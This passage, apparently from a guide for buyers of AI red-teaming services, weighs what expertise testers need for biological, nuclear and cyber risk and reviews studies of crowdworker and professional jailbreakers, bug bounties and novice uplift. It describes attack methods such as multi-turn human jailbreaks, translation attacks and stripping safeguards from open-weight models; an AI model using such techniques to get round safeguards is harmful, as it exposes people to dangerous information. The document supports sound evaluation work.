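Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to have significant expertise in the relevant risk field, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information. For biological testing, a virologist who has never tested a model would not qualify alone, nor would a skilled jailbreaker with no knowledge of biology.

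A developer can go without outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must also consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

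The second exception is defensible because an unqualified evaluator could do harm by giving false reassurance. A developer that treated a weak tester's clean report as a proper check would be worse off than one that admitted it had no proper check.

The developer decides who is adequately qualified, and may prefer not to have outsiders test its model, which it could easily avoid by setting the bar very high. If a developer says it found nobody suitable, a customer or regulator could ask when the call for testers opened, how many people applied and why the developer turned them down. If the call opened only three weeks before release, failing to find anyone would be poor evidence of a shortage of qualified testers.

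The Commission also allows developers to rely on outside evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff. A developer's statement about an evaluator's staffing may therefore just repeat what the evaluator told it.

### NIST's guidance and two state laws

NIST's Generative AI Profile, voluntary US guidance from 2024, is less specific. It links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise, and recommends that teams demonstrate expertise in the relevant field, but does not specify a degree or years of experience. It also distinguishes exercises by members of the public from exercises by specialists, and suggests combining the two where specialists are scarce. For example, specialists could check or rewrite prompts written by the public.

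California and Illinois have recently passed laws about AI auditors. Both laws concern audits of a company's legal compliance. A firm could do such an audit well by reading documents and interviewing staff, which is different work from attacking a model.

California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who sells these audits to join a public register from January 2029. As in the EU code, the expertise requirement applies to the team as a whole. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. Auditors must list relevant certifications when they register, but the law doesn't require any particular ones.

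In California, licensed accountants and accounting firms automatically meet the expertise requirement if they follow their profession's standards when doing this work. Those standards require professional competence, so a careful firm would presumably hire AI specialists. Even so, being on the register will be weak evidence that a firm can assess biological risk. The register will also carry a prominent statement that the state doesn't endorse the firms on it.

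Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require such audits. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an auditing firm to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. On a literal reading, a firm could meet that condition even if those people have since left.

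CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law leaves open who will do the audit. The Senate's version required each audit report to list the personnel involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. Readers could then at least look up these people, which many commercial red-teaming reports don't allow.

California may eventually have more detailed criteria. Another bill, SB 813, would create a commission to set standards for assessing AI systems and criteria for designating qualified auditors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For now, buyers of red teaming in either state will find little in these laws about what an individual tester should know.

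### Biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, a degree, laboratory practice and knowledge of weapons risk are separate qualifications, and many people have only one or two of them.

A degree mainly shows that someone understands the principles of a subject. A doctorate also includes several years of research, but in biology that research may have been done entirely on a computer. A buyer can learn more from the thesis's title and methods than from the university's name.

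Laboratory practice teaches people what written instructions tend to omit, such as which steps usually fail and what a failure looks like. Someone without it might rate a model's answer as dangerous because it resembles a textbook, even though a novice would get stuck early on. They might also overlook a short practical remark that solves the problem that makes most beginners give up. Recent practice is better because equipment and methods change, which is a point in favour of vendors like Signature Science that employ working scientists.

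The type of practice matters too. A university chemist usually works with small quantities, while a process chemist in a factory knows what changes when the quantities are large. For the cleaning-products company's chatbot, the best judge might be someone without a doctorate who has spent five years in a warehouse's safety department and knows how people really store these products.

Knowledge of weapons risk is rarer. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step in an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, with technical and operational barriers throughout. A university virologist may be an authority on one of these stages and know little about the others. Former weapons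 inspectors, defence scientists and biosecurity researchers are more likely to know which barriers stop real attackers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model's abilities, describes two tests that relied on different kinds of experts. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions for one, which covers laboratory methods in virology. For the other, on human pathogens, biosecurity experts chose the pathogens for their potential use in weapons. "Virology expert" and "biosecurity expert" are still vague labels, so a buyer who sees them in a vendor's report should ask what the people had worked on.

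Judges in these fields also have to separate dangerous answers from useful science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in a report in the *Irish Times* (2026) that the information needed to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. A cautious judge who flags everything about a pathogen would give the developer very little idea of what to fix.

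This judgement depends partly on knowing what is already public. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill did not count information towards "catastrophic risk" if people could find it in much the same form from another source. A generalist can search for a phrase but may not recognise the same method when a paper describes it in different terms. An experienced researcher in the right speciality is more likely to know where the method has appeared before.

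A vendor can cover all this with several people. It would be sensible for the buyer to ask which stage of an attack each specialist knows, and who judged the answers about the remaining stages. If nobody judged them, the report should list this as a gap.

### Nuclear and radiological risk

Nuclear testing differs from the other fields because much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer is secret. US law restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the production of their materials, to people with a government clearance and an official reason to see it. A physicist without access can check whether an answer agrees with public science, but can't compare it with secret designs.

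A private company can't solve this problem just by hiring someone with a clearance. Suppose a former weapons scientist reads a model's answer and sees that one detail is right and another is wrong. Saying so in a commercial report could reveal classified information, so she may have to leave out the most important finding without being able to tell the buyer why.

Developers of advanced models therefore need government staff to help judge their models' answers in a secure setting. For example, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to assess its models. Even then, the developer may be told only that an answer is a concern and have to build safeguards without a full explanation.

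A security clearance is evidence of expertise only to the extent that it suggests where someone has worked. Investigators check things like a person's honesty, finances and foreign contacts to decide whether the government can trust them with secrets, but they don't test the person's knowledge of physics. An administrator and a weapons designer could hold the same level of clearance. People also normally lose access to classified information when they leave a job that requires it, so a former clearance is little evidence of what they can check today.

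A buyer without a classified contract usually has no practical way to confirm a tester's security clearance. It can confirm a degree in nuclear engineering, dates of employment at a national laboratory, unclassified publications, and work on reactor safety or international inspections. These are good evidence that the tester can recognise nonsense and identify answers that need an official's attention, but weak evidence that the tester can judge whether a detailed weapons answer is harmless.

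Radiological risks, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are easier for private buyers to test than nuclear risks. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, and the people who protect workers from them learn from largely public material. A certified health physicist with experience securing radioactive sources could judge many of the relevant answers. Vendors often sell chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing as one service, so a buyer should check whether a single "CBRN expert" covers both radiological and nuclear risks.

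Most companies that deploy a chatbot don't need their own nuclear specialist, because they use a model that another company trained and can ask that company what nuclear testing it arranged and with whom. If a vendor offers a small business a full nuclear assessment by anonymous experts with security clearances, the business probably doesn't need the assessment and can't check it.

### Three kinds of cyber specialist

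The European Commission's definition of cyber risk includes finding vulnerabilities, generating exploits, using them in operations and carrying out large-scale attacks, including on critical systems. Few people are skilled in all of these areas. A general hacking certificate shows that someone can break into a practice network, but testing for serious cyber risk may also require exploit development, malware analysis or knowledge of industrial systems.

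Exploit developers, who write code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it, are the right people to judge whether a model has produced a working attack or only a convincing description of one. They can usually find out by running the code on an isolated copy of the target. But an exploit that works once in a laboratory might fail on most real machines, so a good judge would test several versions and settings before calling it serious. The best evidence of this skill is a working exploit for recent, well-protected software, with an explanation the tester can defend in conversation.

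Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to find out what they do. They can tell whether a model's code would spread or avoid detection, or only resembles malware. Investigating real infections and writing exploits for new flaws are different skills, and many specialists have experience in only one, so published analyses and incident response work are more relevant here than a high bug bounty ranking.

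How much damage an attack on a power station or water plant's control system could do depends on the physical equipment as well as the software. If a model can explain how to reach a controller, a network tester may assume the result would be a disaster, while an engineer from the plant knows that a mechanical safety device would prevent it. The engineer might also see that a change that looks trivial on screen would ruin a machine.

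Testers cannot responsibly try such attacks on a working plant, so they get feedback more slowly than in other cyber work. Realistic test rigs help, but they are expensive and each represents only one site. Contest results therefore cannot easily replace experience at a utility or an equipment manufacturer, especially if the tester has seen equipment fail.

A buyer should choose among these specialists according to what the system can do. For a coding assistant that can run programs, the first choice is an exploit developer. An advanced general-purpose model would need all three kinds of specialist, because its developer can't predict what users will attempt. If a vendor offers one "cyber expert" for such a model, the buyer could ask which of the three jobs this person has done for a living.

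### Who gets into the biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, single techniques that make a model answer a range of forbidden questions. Their entry rules show what the companies look for in testers who try to defeat safeguards on biological information.

| Programme | Experience the company looked for | How people get in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | Application |
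| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AI red teaming, security or biosafety | Invitation from a vetted list, or application |
| OpenAI, ongoing, July 2026 | Form asks for affiliation and experience | Application |
| Anthropic, earlier programme | AI security research or demonstrated skill at jailbreaking | Application for an invitation |
| Anthropic, ongoing, March 2026 | No degree or licence listed | Application, then an invitation through HackerOne |

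OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in any one of three areas, so a security researcher with no biology background could apply. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes a similar choice of qualifications for the GPT-5.5 bounty. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* encouraged experienced AI security researchers and proven jailbreakers to apply, and didn't ask for biologists.

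This makes sense because the companies choose the biological threats and judge the harm themselves. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the task was to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) likewise gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and grades the detail and accuracy of the answers with an internal rubric.

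The rewards suggest that the companies value this narrower skill highly. OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made the programme permanent in July. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It offered $25,000 in an earlier contest, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, on an unreleased system that guarded against CBRN questions.

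"Selected for Anthropic's biosafety bounty" on a CV is therefore some evidence of skill at getting past safeguards, and almost none of expertise in biology. It also doesn't mean the person found anything. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement that lets them disclose their selection, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak. A buyer who relies on a claimed success could ask the tester to get that permission. Being on OpenAI's "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" may be a stronger signal, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it vets them.

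Even the jailbreaking skill these bounties measure is of limited use for testing some models. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was cheap and fairly trivial. A company testing such a model therefore gains little by paying for an ingenious jailbreak, and would do better to pay people who can find out what information the model can provide and judge whether it matters.

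### What virologists scored on a virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and several partners published in 2025, offers some evidence of how reliable specialists are. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. They could be relevant to misuse but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the person must select all the true ones and none of the false ones.

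Each virologist answered questions from their own areas of specialisation and could use the internet, but the virologists averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%. It also outperformed 94% of the virologists when compared with each on that person's own set of questions.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the virologists look worse than they were. An expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five statements in a question right only 22% of the time, if the errors are independent. Someone with that score could still give useful advice in a laboratory, although a buyer might reasonably have expected a specialist to judge more than three in four statements correctly.

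The images in many of the questions probably don't explain the low scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions out of 279 in its version of the test. The report also places Beam among the highest-performing models on this kind of knowledge.

The published comparison is between specialists and models, so it does not measure how well a doctorate in virology indicates expertise. A likelihood ratio for the degree would require scores from people without one, and laypeople would probably do much worse. The result suggests that a doctorate does not guarantee a correct answer, even in the holder's own speciality. Virologists are likely to be less reliable still when they grade answers outside their speciality, so buyers should match the grader's speciality to the question rather than only require a "PhD in biology".

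The result is more troubling for graders, who may reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones when a model's answers are beyond their own knowledge. In this setting a correct answer may be dangerous, so a grader who rejects it is telling the buyer that a real hazard is harmless.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 100 detailed answers, of which 44 are correct and would help an attacker, and 56 are wrong and harmless. A specialist who judges each answer correctly 75% of the time would miss 11 of the 44 dangerous answers and raise 14 false alarms. The team could add a second specialist who is equally accurate and makes independent errors. If it flagged every answer that either specialist thought was correct, it would miss only about 3 dangerous answers but raise about 25 false alarms. If it flagged only the answers that both thought were correct, it would miss about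 19 dangerous answers.

In a high-severity domain, the first rule is usually better because another expert can recheck a false alarm. The benefit is smaller if both specialists trained in the same laboratory and share the same misconceptions. Graders could also use references, more time and a second AI model to check individual facts. Checking an answer against a source is often easier than producing it from memory, so a low test score may understate how well a specialist can grade.

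A defender of human experts could reply that the test measures the wrong skill, because working out why an experiment failed is different from knowing whether success would bring an attacker closer to causing harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly describes the test as measuring virology knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. An experienced biosecurity specialist might troubleshoot less well than a model and still know that the step in question was not the main obstacle.

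This reply is plausible and fits Guerra's account of an attack as a long series of barriers, but it is hard to confirm. Guerra says that testing the whole pathway is very difficult, so specialists get little feedback on whether they identified the right obstacle. A specialist's reputation is unlikely to show whether they did, since Burgman and colleagues found reputation a poor guide to accuracy even on questions with known answers.

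A buyer can separate the two skills by asking for two ratings of each serious answer. The first is whether the answer is technically correct, which a specialist can check with references and AI help. The second is how much closer the answer brings a particular kind of attacker to causing harm, with a sentence on what that attacker would still lack. The second rating is the better reason to hire someone with practical experience, and the written explanation gives another specialist a specific claim to dispute.

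## Can generalist labelling workers replace specialists?

Buyers might consider using a labelling company's generalists because virologists and exploit developers are scarce and expensive, and even specialists can judge poorly, as the virology scores show. Generalists with practice at attacking models are good at getting past safeguards, even in fields they know little about. The evidence that they can judge harm in a high-severity domain is much weaker, and giving them an AI model to consult only partly solves this problem.

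### Getting past safeguards

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early large test of generalists. Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to make its chatbots say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. By those ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

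About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also clearly better than others at attacking the models. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused a template that asked for one insult after another. The models had much weaker safeguards than current ones, so the 35% figure is a poor estimate of what a similar crowd would achieve today.

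In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used more experienced attackers, from Scale AI's red team. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before release. All had a university degree, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. Each had up to 30 minutes to get a model to comply with a harmful request, with no limit on the number of conversational turns.

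The team attacked four defended models with 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Gray Swan's model, although no automated attack had succeeded in its developers' published tests. Their success rate against each of the other three was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

Li and colleagues also asked the team to recover biological knowledge from a model whose developers had trained it to unlearn that material, and the testers found this harder. They had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit. The team spent 240 hours on 43 questions and still had a lower success rate than in any of the HarmBench tests. Successful attempts took about 20 minutes on average, so most of the 240 hours probably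 went on failed attempts.

Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need subject experience to recover highly technical knowledge. This is plausible, but they did not compare their red team with biologists. Knowledge that a developer has tried to remove may also be hard for anyone to recover. The red team still did 26 percentage points better than the six automated attacks combined.

These results support hiring generalists as attackers, but they come from an experienced red team. A labelling company that cites them should be able to show that the people it assigns have similar experience.

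### When a jailbreak produces a bad answer

A generalist can see that a model has stopped refusing, but may not be able to tell whether its answer is any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging dangerous answers takes significant expertise, and found a way around the problem. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

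jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right, but after a jailbreak gets only 45% of the questions it answers right, the jailbreak tax is 50%. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even though several were about equally good at stopping refusals. A tester who counts every non-refusal as a dangerous answer could therefore greatly overstate the risk.

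The opposite mistake is for a buyer to assume that an answer obtained through a jailbreak is probably nonsense, and it is becoming more serious as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) ran a similar test on several of Anthropic's models with 28 jailbreaks. The weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but the strongest lost only 7.7%.

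If a jailbreak makes a chatbot less accurate, that may reassure a developer worried about correct answers on weapons, but it increases the risk for a cleaning-products company worried about wrong answers. In both cases, somebody has to know which answers are correct.

Generalists can help by putting harmless questions with known answers through the same jailbreak and counting how many the model still gets right. If accuracy barely falls, the specialist has good reason to take the alarming answers seriously. But the test can't show whether any particular answer is right, and accuracy may fall less on easy questions than on hard ones.

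### Judging whether an answer is dangerous

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked a language model for instructions on making weapons or drugs. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that these workers knew enough to evaluate the replies. They suggested asking specialist organisations to test such subjects, or letting workers flag attacks that need expert evaluation. They also asked workers to rate how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and didn't report them. How actionable a reply is comes close to what a buyer in a high-severity domain most needs to know.

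The crowdworkers often disagreed even about ordinary harms. For each of 1,000 attacks, three reviewers and the attacker rated how successful it was. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 for ratings of simply success or failure. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree about 75% of the time.

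Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main reason the raters disagreed. Most of the attacks concerned things like hate speech and bullying, where people have different standards, and Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Specialists might disagree about these cases just as often, so the result supports giving raters clear criteria but is only weak evidence against using generalists.

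The evidence is better on technical subjects. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) compared experts with skilled people from other fields on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject, answered 65% correctly. The non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

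The researchers wanted questions that a web search couldn't easily answer, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for typical questions. Much of what a model tells an attacker may be easy to look up, but in a high-severity domain the most worrying answers are the hard-to-find ones, and time and a search engine did little to help outsiders judge those.

### How often the experts' own answers are wrong

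Specialists also make mistakes, particularly when they have little time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that subject experts wrote to test AI models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature to check the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

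Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Other subjects have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Repairs could be to the wording or explanation as well as the answer, so not all the repaired questions had wrong answers.

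The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, which contributed to the errors.

The organisers' selection method probably increased the share of wrong official answers. They wanted questions that leading models got wrong, but a model that answers correctly will also be marked wrong if the official answer is mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models are marked wrong on all of those but on only 15% of the rest. The exam would then include 50 questions with wrong official answers and about 143 with right ones, so roughly a quarter of its official answers would be wrong.

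A red-team report can have the same problem. If it lists only cases where a specialist thought the chatbot's advice was wrong, it will include the specialist's errors along with the chatbot's. A buyer could ask how long the grader spent on each serious finding and whether a second specialist checked it. The same precaution applies to any test questions the buyer uses to screen testers.

These audits don't support using generalists, who usually couldn't have noticed the errors. A generalist with an AI search tool might have spotted some of the answers that published research contradicts. The 20% that depended on interpretation would have been much harder to spot.

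The field also affects how much of this judgement a specialist can hand over. In cyber testing, an exploit developer could set up an isolated copy of the target, and a generalist could run the model's code on it and record whether it worked. The specialist would still have to judge how the code would perform elsewhere. Biology and chemistry have no similarly safe test for the most dangerous answers. On nuclear topics, where much of the knowledge is secret, generalists can do little more than pass technical answers on to specialists.

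### Google's instructions to Gemini raters

Labelling companies don't always send difficult material to someone qualified. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini model. Under their earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. New guidelines reportedly required them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject.

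One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better. Google did not dispute the change in the response Engadget printed. It said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but are useful in aggregate. It added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

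The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell whether an answer is clear, well organised and in the right language. But if the company combines a high clarity score with other scores, a reader may take the total as a judgment of the chemistry. The note about missing expertise helps only if somebody reads it and sends the answer to a specialist.

The case concerns ordinary product ratings rather than red teaming. Contractors could still skip harmful content that required special consent forms, so the rule may not have covered the most dangerous material. The case does show why a buyer should ask what a vendor's graders do when they don't understand an answer. If they skip it, the vendor should be able to say who grades it instead.

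### Novices with AI help

A vendor could argue that specialist expertise no longer matters much, because a generalist can ask an AI model about the chemistry. Two recent experiments tested how much models help people without laboratory experience.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. For each task, participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models.

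Novices with models gave between three and four times as many correct answers, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of the scores.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22.2%, novices with only the internet 5.1%, and novices with models 27.7%. By the same rough calculation as before, experts would have judged 74% of individual statements correctly, novices with only the internet 55%, and novices with models 77%. Novices with only the internet therefore did barely better than guessing, which suggests that specialist training matters a lot on this test even though specialists scored badly.

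The comparison with experts favors the novices. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, none with a science or engineering background, took the written and multiple-choice tests, so one or two unusually able participants could have noticeably changed the results. The study is much stronger evidence that models help novices than that novices with models outperform virologists.

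Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices did not elicit the models' best answers. They also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This weakens the case for selling generalists with AI help as a replacement for specialists, because on many of these questions the buyer would have got better answers by asking the model directly.

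Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with assisted novices scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted online.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Novices who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them. A vendor therefore shouldn't let generalists decide which answers need a second opinion based only on how sure they feel.

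Getting an answer right on a computer is also easier than making it work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

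With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

Both experiments measured uplift, so participants didn't have to judge how dangerous a model's answer was. Someone who can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution, especially with references to check it against. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of testers.

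Scale AI's written tests and the laboratory trial are still useful to a buyer. Most people who took the tests were hourly staff, and some participants had evaluated language models before, so they were probably quite similar to the people a labelling company would assign. The trial suggests that someone with correct-looking information can still be far from success. A grader without laboratory experience may not be able to find out where beginners get stuck by asking a model, because models often gave the trial's participants wrong details for one of the tasks.

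A buyer might go further and have an AI model grade the answers instead. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well four models could label texts in finance, biomedicine and law by following experts' guidelines. On average, the models matched the experts' labels between 57% and 68% of the time. Current models are far more capable. The study also counted the experts' labels as correct by definition, so a model that caught an expert's mistake would have scored lower. But the results are another reason to check an AI grader against a specialist before trusting it.

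### Thinking of threats and keeping records

Anthropic's crowdworkers were good at finding varied everyday harms. In a sample of their attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and dishonest behaviour such as cheating. Reviewers also put many attacks under "other" because the attacks didn't fit any of the roughly 19 listed topics. Some workers tried less obvious subjects, such as cruelty to animals and subtle misinformation.

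The generalist workers also missed some types of attack. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to make them produce malicious code. They thought that including more domain experts might have led to some. The workers' instructions never mentioned code, which may also help explain the absence. Anthropic's own staff found a type of role-play attack that was missing from the data the company released.

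A crowd might do fairly well on the cleaning-products chatbot. Several hundred people who clean their own homes would probably ask about cupboards sooner than a research chemist would. They would be less likely to ask about a leaking drum in a warehouse, and few would realise that the chatbot's answer about cupboards was wrong. It would therefore make sense for the company to keep the crowd's questions and have someone with safety training read the answers.

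There is little direct research on how well generalists write reports, but Scale AI's testers had to document their work carefully. For each of the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues collected, the tester recorded the main tactic, the time taken, a model setting that controls how varied its answers are, and notes on what they had tried. Recording these details doesn't require a degree in biology, although rating the severity of a finding often does.

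### What generalists offer

The strongest argument for generalists is that models can fail in a huge number of ways, and a few specialists can't try them all. Generalists also cost less. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 each. If it had paid that rate throughout, all 38,961 conversations would have cost between about $58,000 and $74,000. Specialists would have cost far more, and they would have spent much of their time on conversations that a quick look could dismiss.

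A large headcount doesn't guarantee variety, though. In Anthropic's study, 50 people made most of the attacks, so a buyer who paid for 300 perspectives would mostly have received 50. Capping the number of attacks per person would help. So would paying by the hour or for distinct findings, because paying per conversation encourages people to reuse templates.

A labelling company with workers in many countries can also find native speakers of different languages more easily than a small biosecurity firm can. This is useful because one of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested translates a request into a language in which the model may be worse at recognising harm, such as Serbian or Swahili. Software can do the translating, but a native speaker can write more natural requests, use local slang and notice when the reply makes no sense. Neither Anthropic's study nor Scale AI's tests this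 advantage, because Anthropic hired only in the United States and Scale AI's testers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada.

Generalists may also be more realistic stand-ins for ordinary users. A chemist imitating a confused customer knows which detail matters and may mention it without thinking, while a real beginner leaves it out. If the chatbot then fails to ask for it, that could be the most important finding.

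### Mixed teams

A specialist can write the list of threats and some follow-up questions, generalists can run the conversations, and a specialist can grade the answers. This reserves specialists' time for judgements that need expertise. The arrangement can fail if the generalists decide what the specialist sees.

In Scale AI's process, an attacker rated their own attempt, another person reviewed the attempts marked fully successful, and an AI classifier made a final check. These steps removed false alarms effectively, but reviewers didn't look at attempts that the attacker had marked as failures. This matters little for everyday harms, because the attacker can usually recognise a success, but in biology an attacker could mistake a dangerous answer for a failure. Li and colleagues did, however, grade the biology answers by hand, because their classifier's instructions weren't suited to those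 answers.

In an example with invented figures, generalists collect 1,000 answers, 40 of them dangerous. They flag 60% of the dangerous answers and 20% of the harmless ones, so a specialist receives 216 answers, 24 of them dangerous. At 15 minutes per answer, reviewing these takes the specialist 54 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000, but the specialist never sees 16 of the 40 dangerous answers.

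The specialist could also read a random 100 of the 784 answers that nobody flagged, which would take another 25 hours. The sample would contain about two dangerous answers on average, with roughly a 90% chance of at least one. If the specialist found any, the team would know that the flagging had missed dangerous answers, and the specialist could then read more of the unflagged answers or ask for better flagging rules.

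It may be better for generalists to record only whether the model refused and which subject the answer concerns, which are both fairly easy to judge, and to leave judgments of danger to specialists. Every substantive answer on a high-severity subject would then go to a specialist. Zhai and colleagues did something similar with the exam questions they couldn't settle, labelling each with the kind of expertise needed to resolve it. This costs more than filtering by apparent danger, but it avoids discarding answers because they looked harmless to someone outside the field.

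A buyer can check a team that mixes generalists with a specialist by asking who did each task, what rule decided which answers went to the specialist, and how many of the other answers the specialist spot-checked. If the vendor can't say how many were spot-checked, the specialist named on the report may have reviewed only a small and unrepresentative part of the work.

| Task | Support for using generalists | Evidence | Where a specialist is still needed |
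|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing realistic threats | Good for everyday harms, weak for high-severity domains | Anthropic's crowd tried many subjects but no code attacks | Setting the list of technical threats |
| Getting past safeguards | Strong for people with practice at attacking models | Scale AI's team beat automated attacks, including on biology | Possibly for highly technical knowledge |
| Elicitation | Mixed | Novices with models often scored below the models alone | Choosing follow-up questions |
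| Harm judgement | Weak in high-severity domains, moderate for obvious everyday harms | Outsiders scored 34% on GPQA against experts' 65%; unaided novices scored 5.1% on virology | Grading every serious answer, with a second check |
| Reporting | Moderate, with little direct research | Scale AI's testers documented 537 successful conversations | Rating severity |

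## How can a buyer confirm who did the testing?

A vendor can attach a virologist's CV to a proposal and then give the work to someone else. A credential is evidence about the testing only if several conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the person exists, the credential is theirs and current, the vendor assigned them to the job, and they did the work.

| What has to be true | How it can fail | How to check |
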